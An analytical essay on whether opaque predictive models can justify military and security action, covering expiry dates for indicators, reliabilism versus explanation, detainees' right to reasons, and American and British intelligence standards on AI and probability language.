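Indicators should also have an expiry date. Suppose the risk after a warning is 5.6 percentage points above the normal 1%, and this extra risk halves every year.

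| Time since the last good test | Chance of an attack after a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6% |
| One year | 3.8% |
| Two years | 2.4% |
| Three years | 1.7% |

Moving the drone would stop being worthwhile after about two and a half years. Nobody knows the real rate of decline in advance, so a one-year expiry date would be safer. The indicator would then drop out of the system unless someone produced new evidence for it. Without an expiry date, it might stay until someone proved that it had failed, which could take longer than the war lasts.

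An unexplained indicator needs an earlier expiry date than one with a well-tested explanation, because nobody knows which changes would make it fail.

### Whether reliability is enough

People who defend opaque models often point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century and still aren't certain why it helps. In both cases, the evidence that the drug worked was better than any theory about why.

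Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that it did not. Researchers also gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than those who were not.

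Defenders of opaque models conclude that careful testing matters more than an explanation. They would approve a model only for the exact task on which it had passed a test, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. They also worry that people may treat a readable model's inputs as causes. A hospital that distrusts an accurate model only because nobody can explain it may miss diseases the model would have found.

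*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends a similar position, called computational reliabilism, on computer simulations. It is a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, a person can learn the temperature from a good thermometer without knowing how it works. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation the way a mathematician can check a proof, so requiring complete transparency would rule out most of them. In a later chapter, Durán extends the argument to other algorithms. Unlike advocates of transparency, he looks for reasons to trust an algorithm outside its internal workings.

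This sets a demanding standard for attack warnings. A thermometer has a long record, and the air does not change to make its readings wrong. A model of insurgent attacks may have a few dozen successes against opponents who have since changed their methods. The model might have been reliable last year but not now, in which case reliabilism gives no reason to trust it.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to represent limits how much people can understand from it, rather than the model's complexity or opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, explains that Sullivan compares machine learning models to the simplified toy models that scientists use. Until researchers reduce the uncertainty, a machine learning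 model shows only how something could happen.

Understanding how a model works is different from understanding why an indicator would be linked to attacks. Darkness hides people, so there is good reason to connect dark nights with attacks, even if the neural network that uses moonlight is impossible to read. A one-line formula that predicts attacks from carbon dioxide would be easy to read, but nobody would have evidence that the gas had anything to do with insurgents. Research on trucks, wind and sensors might help explain the pattern, but more research on the formula would not.

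Sullivan's argument is about understanding, so it doesn't directly conflict with Durán and Formanek's. A commander may have good reason to rely on a forecast without understanding attacks any better. But evidence for the link would help the commander decide whether the forecast still applied after the insurgents moved to another valley. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022), Sullivan adds that the importance of opacity depends partly on values other than knowledge. This fits the cost-loss rule, since the same unexplained forecast can be good enough to move a drone but nowhere near good enough to detain someone.

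Readability can also be a practical reason to choose a somewhat less accurate model. A forecast only helps if people use it properly, and doctors may ignore or misread a score they can't interpret. An officer who can see that a warning depends on a religious festival can discard it if the festival moves. A trial comparing the results when people use each model could show whether this makes up for the lost accuracy.

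### Why people facing force deserve reasons

Even if a forecast is reliable, that may not justify using it against someone. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies computational reliabilism to medicine and concludes that reliability gives doctors good reason to trust an algorithm's results. It also holds that this trust alone cannot justify an action, because questions of responsibility and patients' autonomy remain. Unlike a patient, who can at least refuse treatment, someone detained by soldiers has no such choice.

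A reason gives a detained person something to dispute. If soldiers tell a man they saw him bury a bomb on Tuesday, he can show that he was in hospital that day. If they tell him that carbon dioxide was high in his district, he may have no useful reply, even if the reading was accurate. The signal doesn't describe anything he did, and he could not have avoided detention by behaving differently.

Reasons also help others control people who use force. A judge or senior officer can ask whether the soldiers saw the man, whether the light was good, and whether they had a grudge against him. If the only reason is a model's score, the reviewer can check that the model produced it and how often such scores have been right, but not whether this one is wrong.

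One objection is that people don't meet this standard either. Police officers act on hunches, courts sometimes use secret evidence, and people may come up with reasons for a decision after making it. If a model makes fewer mistakes than an officer, insisting on reasons could put more innocent people in detention, which is a serious harm. A model should be compared with real officers, who don't always have good evidence.

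But the objection is a better argument against bad human decisions than for unexplained automated ones. A court can question an officer about a hunch, compare the answers with other evidence and punish a lie. An explanation method can't do this for a model, because it shows how the model used its inputs, not whether the detained man did anything wrong.

People also accept some restrictions without a reason specific to them. Airports search every passenger, and a town may close a road because of a vague threat. These burdens are brief and fall on everyone in the same place. An unexplained warning could reasonably justify closing a road for a night, but a heavy burden on particular people would be much harder to defend.

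### American and British standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, requires analysts to state their uncertainty, whether or not they use AI. The requirement is in a directive known as ICD 203. An official page, *IC Analytic Standards*, dates the directive's latest approval to June 2023. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives two sets of terms for probabilities.

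| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

British intelligence analysts have a similar scale, called the Probability Yardstick, which leaves gaps between its ranges.

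With the carbon dioxide warning, the chance of an attack rises from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely" on the American scale. That wording is correct, but a commander could easily take it as a reason to do nothing. Analysts should therefore also give the percentage and the normal risk, so the commander can see that the risk is more than six times as high as usual.

ODNI also separates likelihood from confidence, which is how sure analysts are about the basis for their judgement. Analysts who give a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as the likelihood. They might write that an attack this week is very unlikely, at about 7%, compared with 1% in a normal week. They could then write in a separate sentence that their confidence is low because nobody has tested the signal in this province.

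The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, state their main assumptions, and consider plausible alternative explanations. For carbon dioxide, this would mean discussing the season, chance, leakage and patrols as well as trucks. Analysts should also identify what new evidence would change their judgement. They could meet these requirements without knowing which explanation was right, as long as they said clearly that they didn't know.

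A separate directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires intelligence agencies to audit their AI systems periodically and test them for unexpected changes in performance. Where relevant, agencies must design the systems so that staff can follow the analytic standards. Staff remain responsible for decisions based on AI and must be able to challenge or reject its results. They should also tell recipients when AI has substantially influenced the data, unless security or operational concerns prevent it.

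Federal law addresses some of the same issues. *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, a section of the US Code, requires policies on continuous monitoring and on when to retrain or retire a model because of its performance. These policies come close to an expiry date, although the law does not require a fixed one. Congress amended the section in December 2025 to require standards for testing models in proportion to risk. The qualities to test include transparency, but the section doesn't define it.

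On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced NSM-25, a Biden administration memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), NSM-25 had slowed adoption. The new memorandum does not require AI systems to be explainable, but it does require testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. It also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting privacy and civil liberties.

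The change leaves a gap in the intelligence directive, which takes its minimum practices for managing risk from NSM-25. The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy for AI in national security systems, and 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review. Some details may stay secret, since the memorandum also calls for a classified annex and allows classified testing methods.

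Civil liberties groups are dissatisfied with the new safeguards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of giving only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

The Department of Homeland Security sets the clearest limit on coercion, in a policy that also covers its intelligence units. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that staff may not rely solely on AI results to arrest or search people, seize property, impose civil penalties or deny government benefits. A carbon dioxide warning could therefore not justify an arrest by itself. But an officer could satisfy this rule by adding a weak reason of their own, such as that the man looked nervous. A recent revision also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the policy, including this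 prohibition, if the exception is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. The chief AI officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons.
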